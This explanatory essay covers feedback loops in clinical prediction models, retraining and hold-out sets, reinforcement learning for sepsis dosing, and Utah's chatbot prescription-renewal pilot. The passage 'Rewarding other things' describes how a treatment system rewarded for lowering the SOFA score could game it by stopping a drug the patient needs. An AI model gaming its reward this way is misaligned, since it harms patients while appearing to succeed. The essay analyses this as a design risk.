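The second theorem applies to a model that is calibrated on the old records and stays calibrated after doctors begin to treat patients according to its predictions. With such a model, for each group, either the treatment didn't change or the change didn't affect the group's average outcome. In the radiotherapy example, the model predicted 40% survival because 40% of the group survived with radiotherapy. If 40% is still correct after the radiotherapy stops, then survival without it must also be 40%.

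A model that stays calibrated in use can still improve treatment decisions, because a decision can help patients without changing the predicted outcome. Van Amsterdam and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that such a model is useless for those decisions. If the center stopped radiotherapy for slow tumors, survival would stay at 60% and the model would stay calibrated, yet 500 people would be spared the side effects of a treatment that did nothing for them. Similarly, the talks about patients' wishes in the Pennsylvania example aren't meant to change the date of death, so a mortality model could prompt many good conversations and remain perfectly calibrated. The theorem matters most when doctors act to change the outcome that the model predicts.

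Retraining would make the cancer center's problem harder to see. The only visible sign of the harm is the 15-point gap between the 40% predicted for fast tumors and the 25% observed. A hospital that noticed this gap might well retrain the model on recent patients. The new version would predict 60% for slow tumors and 25% for fast ones, which would close the gap. Its calibration would be perfect and its AUC would be 0.68, but patients with fast tumors would still fall below the 50% cutoff and get no radiotherapy.

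The retrained model is what Hardt and others call performatively stable, meaning that retraining it on the data it helps produce gives the same model again. Its predictions match outcomes under the current policy, even though that policy is bad.

### When a useful model looks wrong

The opposite loop belongs in the bottom row of the table. Suppose a hospital has 200 high-risk patients and 800 low-risk patients, and without an alert, 50% of the first group and 5% of the second would die. An alert sends doctors to the high-risk group, and treatment halves the deaths there. Total deaths fall from 140 to 90, but the alert's positive predictive value also falls, from 50% to 25%, and the model's AUC falls from 0.80 to 0.70. A hospital that watched only these two accuracy measures might switch off an alert that had prevented 50 deaths. The Taiwanese ECG alerts would have the same problem if they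 worked as reported.

Retraining can then undo the benefit. A model trained on the treated patients would predict a 25% risk for the high-risk group. If the alert threshold were 30%, the alerts would stop, deaths would return to 50%, and the next retraining would start the alerts again. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (Chislett, Aslett and colleagues, 2024) describes the same mechanism with QRISK3, which predicts the 10-year risk of cardiovascular disease. Doctors may prescribe statins to patients with high scores. If the drugs work, a model retrained on those patients will underestimate the risk for similar people.

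Repeated retraining sometimes settles on a stable prediction rather than swinging back and forth forever. Hardt studied cases where the outcome depends partly on factors the model can't influence, such as how ill the patient is, and partly on the prediction itself. Suppose a group's risk of death would be 60% if doctors had no prediction, and each point of predicted risk lowers it by half a point because doctors pay more attention. A prediction of 60% brings the death rate down to 30%. Retraining lowers the prediction to 30%, doctors pay less attention, and the death rate rises to 45%. With further retraining, the death rate moves to 37.5%, then 41.25%, and eventually settles at 40%. If predictions had a much stronger effect, plain retraining might never settle, but Hardt proves that a large enough penalty on extreme predictions makes it converge.

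The 40% estimate is accurate only while doctors keep responding in the same way. A doctor who took it as the patient's risk without extra attention would underestimate that risk by 20 points.

The alert example can't settle like this, because a patient is either above the threshold or below it and no single score is stable. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) proves that, whatever effect the predictions have on the data, developers can always find a stable mixture, in which the system chooses at random among several models. For the 200 high-risk patients, the mixture could consist of models that predict just above and just below 30%, with 80% of the patients getting an alert. About 30% of the group would then die, as the models predict. But stable predictions are not worth having here, because 40 patients would miss a treatment that works, and about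 ten more people would die than if every high-risk patient had an alert.

### Retraining in simulated intensive care

*Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (Vaid, Sawant and colleagues, 2022; final version 2023) gives some idea of how large these effects might be with realistic patient data. It describes a simulation based on the records of 130,000 intensive care admissions in New York and Boston. No doctor saw the models' predictions, so the researchers altered the records to imitate what would have happened if doctors had seen them.

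They tested the retraining of a mortality model on the Boston records:

1. They divided the records into ten periods of equal length, trained a model on one period, and set its threshold to flag 90% of the deaths.
2. They applied the model to the next period. For some of the patients it had correctly flagged, they changed the recorded outcome from death to survival, as if the warning had saved them.
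3. They retrained the model with the altered records, reset the threshold, and moved on to the next period.

Even when only 5% of the correct warnings prevented a death, one round of retraining lowered the AUC from 0.82 to 0.74 and specificity from 44% to 27%. Specificity is the share of survivors whom the model does not flag, so false alarms would rise from 560 to 730 per 1,000 survivors. The retrained models also tended to underestimate risk.

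ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* reports that, in the published version, the mortality model lost 9% to 39% of its specificity after one retraining. These losses are relative, so the fall from 44% to 27%, which is 17 percentage points, counts as a 39% loss.

Two other tests involved more than one model. Vaid and colleagues first simulated a model that helped doctors prevent kidney injuries, and so prevented some of the resulting deaths. A new mortality model trained on those records lost 8% to 15% of its specificity. They then ran both models together. When doctors act on one model's prediction, the patient's condition changes and the other model's prediction is out of date. This lowered the models' effective accuracy by 1% to 28%. Vaid and colleagues recommend recalculating all relevant predictions whenever a patient's treatment changes.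 An agent that took several actions in a row based on old scores would have the same problem.

Retraining reduced specificity by a surprising amount. Averaged over all rounds, specificity fell from 60% to 48% when 5% of correct warnings worked, and to 41% when 50% did. A tenfold increase in the share of correct warnings that worked less than doubled the drop, so something else probably contributed to it.

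Neglect is one possible cause of the damage from retraining. Vaid and colleagues assumed that doctors would pay too little attention to some patients whom the model rated as safe, so they changed 1% of the survivors it had correctly rated as safe to deaths. Suppose 1,000 admissions include 50 deaths, and the model flags 45 of those patients and rates about 420 survivors as safe. If doctors save 5% of the 45, about two deaths become survivals, while 1% neglect turns about four survivals into deaths. Those four patients looked healthy, and a model that has to catch 90% of deaths may need a much lower threshold to include patients like them. Vaid and colleagues say retraining damages a model even without neglect, but their main figures include it. Sensitivity and specificity also varied a lot from one period to the next, so the result of a single retraining is uncertain.

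The losses leveled off after two or three rounds. That fits Hardt's finding that retraining can stabilize, but here it stabilized at a lower level of accuracy.

Another simulation found that retraining helped. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* (2026) tested a model that predicts which emergency patients a hospital will admit. From 2018 to 2023, its average AUC was 0.875 without retraining and 0.893 with retraining every six months. The predictions presumably never influenced those patients' care, so retraining only had to correct for outside changes, not for the model's own effects. Hospitals have to deal with both. The Pennsylvania model's trouble in the pandemic shows the risk of leaving a model alone, but Vaid's simulation shows that retraining can also be harmful if it ignores how the predictions affected care.

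### Withholding scores from some patients

The most direct remedy is to keep a hold-out set, a group of patients whose care the predictions don't affect. A hospital chooses these patients at random and doesn't show their scores to their doctors. They still get ordinary care and can have any treatment that other patients can. Developers then retrain the model only on the hold-out patients' records, so it estimates risk under ordinary care. Comparing these patients with the others also shows whether showing doctors the scores helps patients.

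According to *Holdouts set for safe predictive model updating* (2022), it isn't sufficient to use patients whom the model flagged but doctors left alone. Doctors usually have a reason for leaving a flagged patient alone, as they did with the Tennessee patients who were in remission, so these patients can't represent the rest.

The ethical objection to a hold-out set is that a doctor owes each patient the best information available, and the hospital deliberately withholds some of it for the sake of future patients, perhaps without asking. Chislett and colleagues reply that without a hold-out set the scores may get worse for everyone, including high-risk patients whose danger the retrained model underestimates. Asking for volunteers would respect patients' choices, but volunteers tend to differ from other patients, so the new model might work less well for people who rarely volunteer. Choosing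 whole hospitals or regions at random would let each doctor use all the information available locally, but it would also make a patient's care depend on where she lives.

The objection to a hold-out set is strongest where alerts save the most lives, which is also where they distort the data most. At Yale, about as many patients died with the alert as without it, so withholding it did no measurable harm. A hold-out set there would be easy to defend but hardly needed. At the rate in the Taiwanese trial, withholding alerts from 1,400 people could lead to ten more deaths. It's hard to see how better predictions later could justify that without the patients' consent.

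*Holdouts set for safe predictive model updating* notes that in some settings every patient must have a score, and that the model will then be less accurate. Withholding scores is more acceptable, it suggests, for conditions such as tooth decay and minor sexually transmitted infections. Withholding reminders to hold a conversation is probably also acceptable, at least for a short time. Hospitals often introduce such programs in stages, so the clinics still waiting can serve as a temporary hold-out set, as they could have in the Pennsylvania trial.

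### Logs, causal models and random predictions

Vaid and colleagues want hospitals to record how and when a prediction affects a patient's care. Developers could then leave affected patients out of the training data or add a marker to their records. Neither step fully restored accuracy in the simulation. Leaving patients out makes deaths rarer in the data, and models trained with the marker relied on it too heavily.

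A prediction's influence is also hard to record. Chislett and colleagues point out that nobody can measure how much a heart-surgery risk score influenced a decision to operate. An agent's own orders would be easier to log than a doctor's change of mind, but even a complete log wouldn't show what would have happened without those orders.

A causal model predicts the outcome under each treatment option. At the cancer center, it would predict a 40% chance of survival with radiotherapy and 25% without it for a patient with a fast tumor, and 60% either way for a patient with a slow tumor. The center would then know to give radiotherapy to patients with fast tumors. In *The Risks of Risk Assessment*, van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2025) use the term "causal blind spots" for the problems that arise when doctors base treatment on ordinary prediction models.

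But the center had always treated everyone, so its records contain nothing about untreated patients. The center would need a randomized trial, or records from elsewhere and some confidence that unrecorded differences between treated and untreated patients don't explain the results. For any model meant to guide treatment, van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend randomizing which caregivers can use it and comparing their patients' outcomes. They criticize American and European regulators for planning to monitor mainly how well models predict.

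Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose checking for a feedback loop before anyone trains a model. In their method, called intervention testing, researchers randomly assign each case one of two predictions and later compare the outcomes of the two groups. The assignment must be random because real predictions depend on how ill the patients are, so patients predicted to die by a good model will die more often even if nobody acts on the prediction.

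They also estimate how many cases each group needs. If *s* is the sum of the two outcome rates and *d* is the difference between them, each group needs 3.84 × (2*s* − *s*²) / (2*d*²) cases at the usual 5% significance level. Distinguishing survival of 40% from 25%, as in the fast-tumor group, takes about 75 patients in each group. Distinguishing the Taiwanese death rates of 4.3% and 3.6% takes about 5,900. These numbers are optimistic, because at that size the test would detect a real effect only about half the time. Doubling them would raise that chance to roughly the 80% that trials usually aim for.

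The method assumes that a prediction affects everyone in much the same way, so it could miss a feedback loop that helps some patients and harms others. Gower-Winter and Krempl tested it on six public datasets with simulated effects and on a seventh, Open Bandits. They did not test it with doctors treating patients.

In a clinic, giving doctors random predictions would be harder to defend than withholding predictions, because some doctors would be told without any basis that a patient was likely to die. After a cardiac arrest, such a message could lead a family to agree to withdraw life support. Written cases, like those in the lung cancer experiment by Parikh and colleagues, avoid this danger and can show whether predictions would change doctors' recommendations, but they can't show the effect on patients' outcomes.

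### Have hospitals measured such a loop?

The proof shows that a model can cause harm while its AUC rises, but not how often this happens. Van Amsterdam and colleagues used no patient data. Real models have many inputs, doctors already treat some patients and not others before a model is introduced, and they don't always follow its advice. The table of AUC changes therefore isn't a reliable test of a real model. Vaid and colleagues used real records, but they chose how many deaths the warnings prevented and how many patients doctors neglected.

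None of these studies followed a complete loop in a working hospital, from a prediction to a change in care, a different outcome and a retrained model. In the alert trials, the predictions had no visible effect on deaths at Yale but apparently prevented some in Taiwan. Neither trial tested the effect of retraining the model on those patients. The conditions for a full loop exist at Mayo, which updated its referral model with admissions from a period when the tool was prompting referrals.

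Researchers could use a standard randomized trial to measure how much accuracy a model loses when it is trained on patients whose care was influenced by earlier predictions. After the trial, they could train one model on the patients whose doctors saw the predictions and another on those whose doctors didn't, then test both on new patients receiving ordinary care. If the first model were less accurate, the difference would be that loss.

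*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) calls these loops an "under-recognised threat", but notes that few such models have improved outcomes for patients. A model that changes little about care can't distort its own data much, so strong loops may still be uncommon. Doctors who ignored the alerts at Yale, for example, kept the predictions from affecting the data. Strong loops would become more likely if software started or stopped treatment itself.

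## Survival as the reward: reinforcement learning for sepsis treatment

Software that started or stopped treatment itself would need a goal, and in intensive care the obvious goal is to keep patients alive. Researchers have trained systems with this goal since the late 2010s, most often for sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. These systems learn to choose treatments that avoid death, rather than to predict it.

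Besides treating the infection, doctors support a sepsis patient's blood pressure with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that tighten the blood vessels. Too little of either can leave the organs without enough blood, and too much can also injure them. *Artificial intelligence in health care* reports that over 40% of patients with septic shock, the most dangerous form of sepsis, die in hospital, and that doctors still disagree about the right balance of fluids and vasopressors.

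### How the AI Clinician learned to choose doses

Reinforcement learning trains software to make a series of decisions that earns the highest total reward. A program learning a board game can play millions of games and find out which moves tend to win. Medical researchers can't let a program experiment on patients this way, so they mostly train it on records of what doctors did and what happened next.

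The best-known system of this kind is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) presented in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They built it from records of 17,083 intensive care admissions at a Boston hospital.

1. **States.** They cut up to 72 hours of each patient's record into four-hour blocks and described each block with 48 variables, such as age, blood pressure and laboratory results. A clustering program then sorted the blocks into 750 groups, or states, of similar patients.
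2. **Actions.** They divided fluids and vasopressors into five dose levels each, including none, which gave 25 combinations.
3. **Transitions.** For each state and combination of doses, they counted how often patients moved to each of the other states, left intensive care or died. They ignored transitions seen fewer than five times, to keep the system from recommending treatments doctors had hardly ever tried.
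4. **Reward.** A patient who was alive after 90 days earned the system 100 points, and a patient who had died cost it 100. Nothing else counted.

The software then worked backward from these final scores. Suppose that after one dose, 70% of patients move to a state worth 80 points and 30% move to a state worth −20. That dose is worth 0.7 × 80 − 0.3 × 20 = 50 points. If another dose moves only 60% to the better state and the rest to the worse one, it is worth 40 points, so the software selects the first dose. Repeating this calculation across all 750 states produces a policy, a recommended dose for every state.

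Komorowski and colleagues tested the policy on records of 79,073 admissions to 128 other American intensive care units. On average, the policy recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors had given. Patients had received vasopressors 17% of the time and would have received them 30% of the time under the policy.

The doctors' treatment had an estimated value of 56.9 points and the AI Clinician's had an estimated value of 84.5. If survivors score 100 and deaths score −100, an average of 84.5 means that fewer than 8% of patients die, but 16.4% of these patients had died in the hospital. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), a study of how clinicians respond to such advice, cites a similar potential fall in mortality, from about 13% to about 5%. Komorowski and colleagues noted that a decade or more of attempts to reduce sepsis deaths with new treatments had failed, so it would be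 very surprising if better dosing of two old treatments halved deaths.

### Estimating survival without treating anyone

The AI Clinician had not been used to treat any patients, so Komorowski and colleagues estimated its value by importance sampling, which gives most weight to past patients whose doctors happened to do what the AI Clinician would have recommended.

Suppose doctors gave a high dose to 80 of 100 similar patients and a low dose to the other 20, and 18 of those 20 survived. To estimate survival if everyone had the low dose, the method counts each of the 20 patients five times and ignores the other 80. The resulting estimate of 90% is correct if doctors chose the dose at random, but too optimistic if they gave the low dose to patients who looked less ill.

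When treatment involves a series of decisions, the estimate may also depend on very few patients. For each decision, the method divides the chance that the new policy would choose the recorded dose by the chance that doctors would choose it, then multiplies these ratios over the whole stay. If the policy recommends a single dose at each decision, every other dose has a chance of zero, so one disagreement removes the patient from the estimate. If doctors agree with the policy half the time, about one patient in 16 will match it for four decisions in a row, and about one in 8,192 for 13.

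In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) trained a similar sepsis policy on the Boston records and tested it on 3,855 patients. On average, only 25 of them counted toward the estimate of its performance. Those patients had unusually short stays, with about four recorded decisions each, compared with 13 for patients in general. Even a policy that always copied the doctors' most common choice matched only 167 patients.

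Komorowski and colleagues knew about this problem, and three of them had also co-written Gottesman's paper, which came out a few months before their own. In their evaluation, they assumed that the AI Clinician's recommended dose combination would be given 99% of the time and some other combination 1% of the time, so that no patient's weight fell to zero. But if the 1% is spread evenly over the other 24 combinations, and doctors use the recommended combination as often as the one the patient received, a single disagreement still cuts the patient's weight by a factor of about 2,400.

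The researchers built 500 versions of the AI Clinician and kept the one with the best cautious estimate of performance. Picking the highest of 500 noisy estimates favors a version whose estimate is too high by chance. Testing that version on other hospitals' patients protects against this, but not against a bias that affects both sets of records, such as doctors giving sicker patients higher doses. The estimate also depended on how the researchers modeled the doctors' choices. When they tried 500 versions of that model, the AI Clinician was clearly better than the doctors in 66% of them.

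The recommendations can be unstable, and a policy that would recommend a different dose after being rerun isn't ready for use on patients. Gottesman and colleagues sorted patients into 100 states, then repeated the sorting from different random starting points. The new policies agreed with the original on only 26% of treatment choices. *Is deep reinforcement learning ready for practical applications in healthcare* likewise found that a sepsis policy could change significantly with the inputs, the length of the time blocks, the reward or the random seed.

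### Were deaths lowest when doctors agreed with the system?

The AI Clinician paper's most intuitive evidence was a pair of U-shaped graphs. Mortality was lowest among patients whose doses were close to the recommended ones, and it rose as doctors gave more or less than the recommended dose.

Gottesman and colleagues drew the same kind of graph for their own policy, a policy that chose doses at random, and one that never treated anybody. All three graphs were U-shaped, and for vasopressors the curves were indistinguishable. The sickest patients get the highest doses and die most often, so any policy that mostly recommends small doses will seem to match doctors' doses for the patients who survive. Such graphs therefore offer almost no support for the claim that following the AI Clinician would save lives.

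In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) acknowledged another weakness of the AI Clinician's graphs. The graphs average the difference in dose over a patient's stay, so someone who got a liter too much fluid and later a liter too little counts as a perfect match.

### The dispute with Jeter and colleagues

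That 2019 paper was a reply to Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), who asked in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* whether the system had learned anything useful. They pointed to a graph in the original paper that gave a value for never using fluids or vasopressors. In most of the 500 versions, this scored higher than what the doctors had done, though few people would believe that withholding both is better for sepsis patients.

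Komorowski and colleagues replied that the estimate for no treatment uses only patients who received none, and these were the healthiest. They argued that the AI Clinician could not have benefited from the same bias, since it recommended more vasopressor than doctors gave. Their reply shows that the system had not simply learned to do nothing. But they also conceded that the method can rate a terrible policy above real doctors because of which patients happen to match it. Patients who match the AI Clinician for a whole stay could be unusual in some other way.

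Jeter and colleagues also argued that the evaluation favors the system in the hardest cases. When a very sick patient dies despite good care, the death counts against the doctors but hardly counts against a policy that would have chosen a different treatment. Komorowski and colleagues answered that the records provide little evidence whenever the doctors and the policy disagree, whoever was right. This is true, so the records are least informative where the system's advice is new. They reported that doctors had chosen the recommended treatment more than 5% of the time in 513 of the 750 states. In the other 237 states, nearly a third of the total, doctors had chosen it 5% of the time or less.

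The most vivid criticism is the least convincing. Jeter and colleagues built their own version of the system using data from 5,366 sicker patients, and described one patient whose blood pressure stayed dangerously low for hours while their system recommended no treatment. Komorowski and colleagues objected that the example involved only one patient and came from a different model. They also noted that the patient's real doctors had tolerated very low pressure for more than ten hours, and suspected an unrecorded reason. Perhaps the doctors had stopped trying to prolong the patient's life, but nobody seems to have checked.

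The two sides agreed more about whether the system was ready for use than their tone suggests. Jeter and colleagues feared harm if hospitals deployed it, and Komorowski and colleagues wrote that it was "nowhere near ready" to direct treatment. Earlier publicity was less careful. In *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients*, Wighton announced for Imperial College London that the technology had been "found to predict the best treatment strategy".

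### What 90-day survival leaves out

Jeter and colleagues wanted the reward to include short-term goals such as a healthy blood pressure. Komorowski and colleagues said they had chosen 90-day survival because "this is what matters to patients", and they cited trials in which treatments that improved blood pressure, urine output or oxygen levels had led to worse survival. This is a good argument against rewarding better numbers on a monitor. It doesn't show that survival is all that matters to patients. Here is how the reward would treat five invented patients:

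| What happens to the patient | Reward |
|---|---|
| Recovers and goes home | +100 |
| Is alive on day 90 but no longer recognizes her family | +100 |
| Dies on day 95 after three months in intensive care | +100 |
| Goes home with hospice care and dies on day 30 | −100 |
| Refuses a ventilator and dies comfortably, as she wished | −100 |

The hospice patient would have scored +100 instead of −100 in the test on other hospitals' records. Those records did not include survival at 90 days, so Komorowski and colleagues counted only deaths in the hospital.

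The system also discounts later results by 1% for each four-hour block, which is a standard technique. For patients who will die whatever doctors do, this rewards delaying death. The penalty is 98 points for a death in the third block and 84 for one in the eighteenth, so the system scores higher when the patient dies after three days instead of 12 hours. Some families would want those extra days, but the scoring favors the delay even for patients who would dread it.

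Nothing in the paper's description of the 48 variables covers what a patient has agreed to, so the AI Clinician would recommend the same dose for two people with the same test results even if one had refused intensive care. It also can't recommend asking the patient, because it can only recommend doses. Having few actions to choose from can also lead a system to overuse them. When Gottesman and colleagues let a system decide only when to put patients on a ventilator, it chose ventilation noticeably more often than doctors did. It had learned which patients needed more care, but ventilation was the only treatment it could choose. The excess disappeared once they added fluids and vasopressors to its options.

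### How comfort care distorts the lesson

Patients who choose comfort care can also change what the system recommends for everyone else. Suppose 100 patients in the same clinical state get a low dose while doctors try to save them, and 20 die. Another 20 get the low dose because they have chosen comfort care, and 18 die. The records then show 38 deaths among 120 low-dose patients, or 32%. If 25% of similar patients die with a high dose, the system will recommend the high dose, even though the low dose is better for patients who want to live.

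Komorowski and colleagues anticipated this and excluded patients from whom doctors had withdrawn treatment. The records did not clearly label these patients, so the researchers removed anyone who had received vasopressors, was off them at the end of the recorded period and died within 24 hours.

The rule misses a patient who declined vasopressors from the start, and one who left for hospice and died in the third week. It also removes some deaths that the system should have learned from. If a doctor stopped vasopressors too early and the patient died the next day, the rule would delete that death. Patients who survived the same decision would stay in the data, so stopping vasopressors would look safer than it is.

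### Rewarding other things

Many later systems reward signs of recovery during treatment, which gives the software more to learn from than one result at the end. The sepsis part of *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) bases its reward on the severity of organ failure. Another common reward combines lactate, a blood marker of poor oxygen supply, with SOFA, the organ-failure score that some states planned to use for rationing ventilators.

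These rewards are easier to game. In the traditional SOFA score, a patient with untreated low blood pressure gets one point for circulation, and a patient on a small dose of the vasopressor norepinephrine gets three. A system rewarded for lowering SOFA could take two points off the score by stopping a drug the patient needs. *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2019) gives the opposite example of a system that is rewarded only for blood pressure and causes lasting harm by giving too much vasopressor.

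Another approach is to identify dead ends, states from which a patient will die whatever doctors do. The software estimates how likely each treatment is to lead to one and rules out the most dangerous, leaving doctors to choose among the rest. This aim is more modest than finding the best dose, and past records are probably better suited to it. But a state can look like a dead end because doctors usually withdraw life support from patients in it, as in the coma records.

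Researchers have also tried to infer the goal from clinicians. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) learns a reward from the written notes in patients' records. It compares that reward with survival alone, SOFA plus lactate, and a score based on vital signs, using the same learning method each time so that any difference in the policies comes from the reward. Notes can include information that blood tests don't provide, such as pain or a family meeting. But clinicians write the notes and may record little about what the patient wanted.

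VentPilot, which recommends ventilator settings, incorporates the preferences of intensive care doctors. Nonalgorithmic's *VentPilot’s ventilator-free days were an association. What would make them a benefit?* (2026) reports that patients whose care more closely resembled VentPilot's recommendations had 5.0 more days off the ventilator at a Seoul hospital and 3.1 more at Mayo Clinic. As with the AI Clinician's graphs, the patients whose care matched may have been easier to treat. Doctors' preferences can also differ from those of their patients, and the Tennessee patients turned down many referrals that their doctors had let through.

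### From records to the bedside

There appears to be no published trial in which doctors treated sepsis patients according to a policy learned this way. New studies still rely on old records. For example, *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) used them to train a system to choose steroid doses.

Some experiments have tested doctors rather than patients. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* used 24 patient scenarios to study how the AI Clinician's suggestions affect the doses doctors prescribe. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) examined how critical care physicians chose treatments when given AI advice, and scored each treatment by expert ratings. Such experiments can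 show whether advice moves doctors toward the treatments experts prefer, but they can't show whether more patients would survive.

Randomized trials of simpler rules indirectly test the AI Clinician's average advice to use less fluid and more vasopressor. *Early Vasopressor Initiation Before Complete Fluid Resuscitation in Adults With Septic Shock*, a 2026 systematic review, found that starting vasopressors early was safe and reduced fluid use, but did not improve survival in two large randomized trials. It attributes the conflicting results of observational studies largely to differences in how sick the patients were. Physicians reviewing the ARISE FLUIDS trial for McMaster PLUS reported that less fluid with earlier vasopressors did not increase days alive.

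These trials applied one rule to everybody, while the AI Clinician varies the dose by patient. Early vasopressors may still help a particular subgroup, according to the review. But the trials make the original estimate much harder to believe, because if the AI Clinician's advice could halve deaths, one would expect a general shift in the same direction to have had some visible effect.

OVISS, a more recent system, recommends when to add vasopressin, a second vasopressor, for patients already on norepinephrine. The Bottom Line's *OVISS* lists 14,453 patients from four datasets, 3,608 of whom were used to train the model. Lesnick reported for JournalFeed that patients whose treatment matched the model's advice were less likely to die in the hospital. *ABC'S of AI*, a guide for clinicians, urges similar caution here because the benefit was larger than expected. Earlier trials of vasopressin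 and similar drugs had found a relative risk of death of 0.95, with an interval from 0.87 to 1.04.

*Septischer Schock* (Deutsches Ärzteblatt, November 2026) reported a randomized trial in which starting vasopressin earlier improved neither survival nor other outcomes. This was probably the trial described in *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock*, which assigned hospitals to add vasopressin either at a low dose of other vasopressors or at a dose four times higher. Doctors could depart from the assigned strategy, which may have hidden a small effect. The trial also did not test OVISS, whose advice depends on the patient. But if OVISS works, its benefit must come from choosing the right patients and moments. Only a trial that randomizes patients or hospitals to follow its advice can show whether it works.

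Such a trial would need to measure more than mortality. *Effects of an early restrictive versus liberal fluid strategy* (2026) reports a randomized trial of fluids in sepsis that assessed patients' long-term functioning.

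## Language-model agents in medicine and end-of-life decisions

The sepsis systems have only been tested on old records and written cases, but an agent that converses with patients already renews prescriptions in Utah. The US government is also paying for agents that would adjust heart patients' drugs. Conversational agents like these are usually built on language models, which are AI systems trained on large amounts of text. No agent is publicly known to direct end-of-life care on its own, but some will deal with people who are close to death.

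### Renewing prescriptions in Utah

Since January 2026, people in Utah have been able to renew some prescriptions through a chatbot run by the company Doctronic. The patient chooses from about 190 drugs, answers a few questions and pays $4, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026). Perrone (2026) explained in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* that state and federal laws allow only licensed professionals to prescribe. Utah got around this with a "regulatory sandbox", in which officials waive a rule for one company for a limited time.

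According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, Doctronic's software can renew a prescription that a physician has already written, but it can't start a drug, change a dose, or renew controlled substances such as opioids. At first, a physician reviews each renewal before the pharmacy receives it. After 250 renewals in a group of drugs, and with the state's approval, the software can send that group's renewals straight to the pharmacy. Nonalgorithmic reports that doctors review the next 1,000 after they are sent, and that the software then involves a clinician only when its own rules require it.

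Under the original agreement, 250 renewals of any kind would have been enough to move every drug on the list to the next stage. Routine renewals of blood pressure pills could therefore have allowed the software to renew blood thinners without prior review, so counting by group is an improvement.

The pilot's first term ended in October 2026, and the state can extend it by up to two years. Nonalgorithmic still described the service as available in mid-November.

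### Working from a pharmacy record

Doctronic's software can check what pharmacies have dispensed to a patient, but it may not have the patient's health record. It may lack recent blood tests, blood pressure readings, new diagnoses and notes from hospital stays (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *Policy Memorandum*, 2026). For example, a hospital doctor may have stopped a drug whose prescription still looks active.

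The American College of Physicians objected to the pilot partly because a renewal can require checking whether the patient's treatment goals have changed. Suppose a woman has entered hospice and no longer wants her cholesterol drug. Her pharmacy record may look the same as it did a year ago, so if the chatbot doesn't ask about her goals, it could keep renewing the drug. Researchers wrote in *JAMA Internal Medicine* that "rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see," a passage that Nonalgorithmic quotes.

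The state office can fairly reply that pharmacists already give emergency refills from dispensing records, and that doctors covering for colleagues often approve renewals with little review. About 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, so requiring a full record could shut out the people who most need an easier way to get their drugs. The memorandum cites an estimate that about 125,000 Americans die each year in connection with not taking medicines as prescribed. But it also acknowledges that an up-to-date record matters most for long-term illness, which is what Doctronic's drugs treat.

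As a compromise, the office recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or have a free remote appointment with a clinician, but still be allowed to renew the drug if they declined both. Doctronic would also record why they declined. In the Tennessee trial, the reasons were unknown for most of the patients who didn't take up palliative care.

One of the office's main arguments for this compromise is that the list already excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. But in the same memorandum, the office asks for current laboratory results before Doctronic releases three drugs that prevent blood clots, and for a blood test within 30 days of the first refill of chlorthalidone, a diuretic. Nonalgorithmic names two more drugs on the list that need blood tests, one for the thyroid and one for heart failure. The exclusion was therefore incomplete, which makes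 the case for requiring a full record stronger than the office acknowledged.

### Early results

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and Doctronic's physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. So in roughly six or seven of every 100 requests, the software recommended a renewal that the reviewing doctor did not support. The doctors were there to catch these, but under the later stages of the plan they would see them only after the pharmacy had the order, if at all.

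The State of Utah gives a more favorable account in its presentation to the licensing board. It says that reviewers agreed with the software about as often as they agreed with each other, that most disagreements involved mild risks, and that the software was generally too cautious. Agreement between doctors is a sensible benchmark, since two doctors won't always make the same decision. But the software's result is less convincing if the reviewers could see its recommendation first, as the doctors in Stanford's audit could.

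Nonalgorithmic summarizes later figures that journalists obtained from the state. From January through September, the software completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests, or about a quarter. Doctors were still approving every renewal in July, so a human probably reviewed most or all of the completed requests. In 13 of the renewals that physicians reviewed, both reviewers disagreed with the software and raised a safety concern.

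Doctronic reports 97% agreement with doctors and no adverse events. Ten volunteer clinicians are now checking the company's data for the state. Even if there were no adverse events in about 600 renewals, the true rate could be as high as one in 200. Some harms would also be hard to notice. If a patient's kidneys slowly got worse on a renewed drug, the patient and Doctronic might both miss the connection.

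About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. It also reported no robust evidence that patients benefit, because the state had put off measuring most outcomes until later phases. An outside team that tried to make the software misbehave had found possible vulnerabilities, though the office thought typical users were unlikely to be harmed.

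### Who can stop a renewal

A patient can ask for a human at any time, and a pharmacist can send a questionable refill to one of the company's physicians. The state can end the agreement at any time, for any reason.

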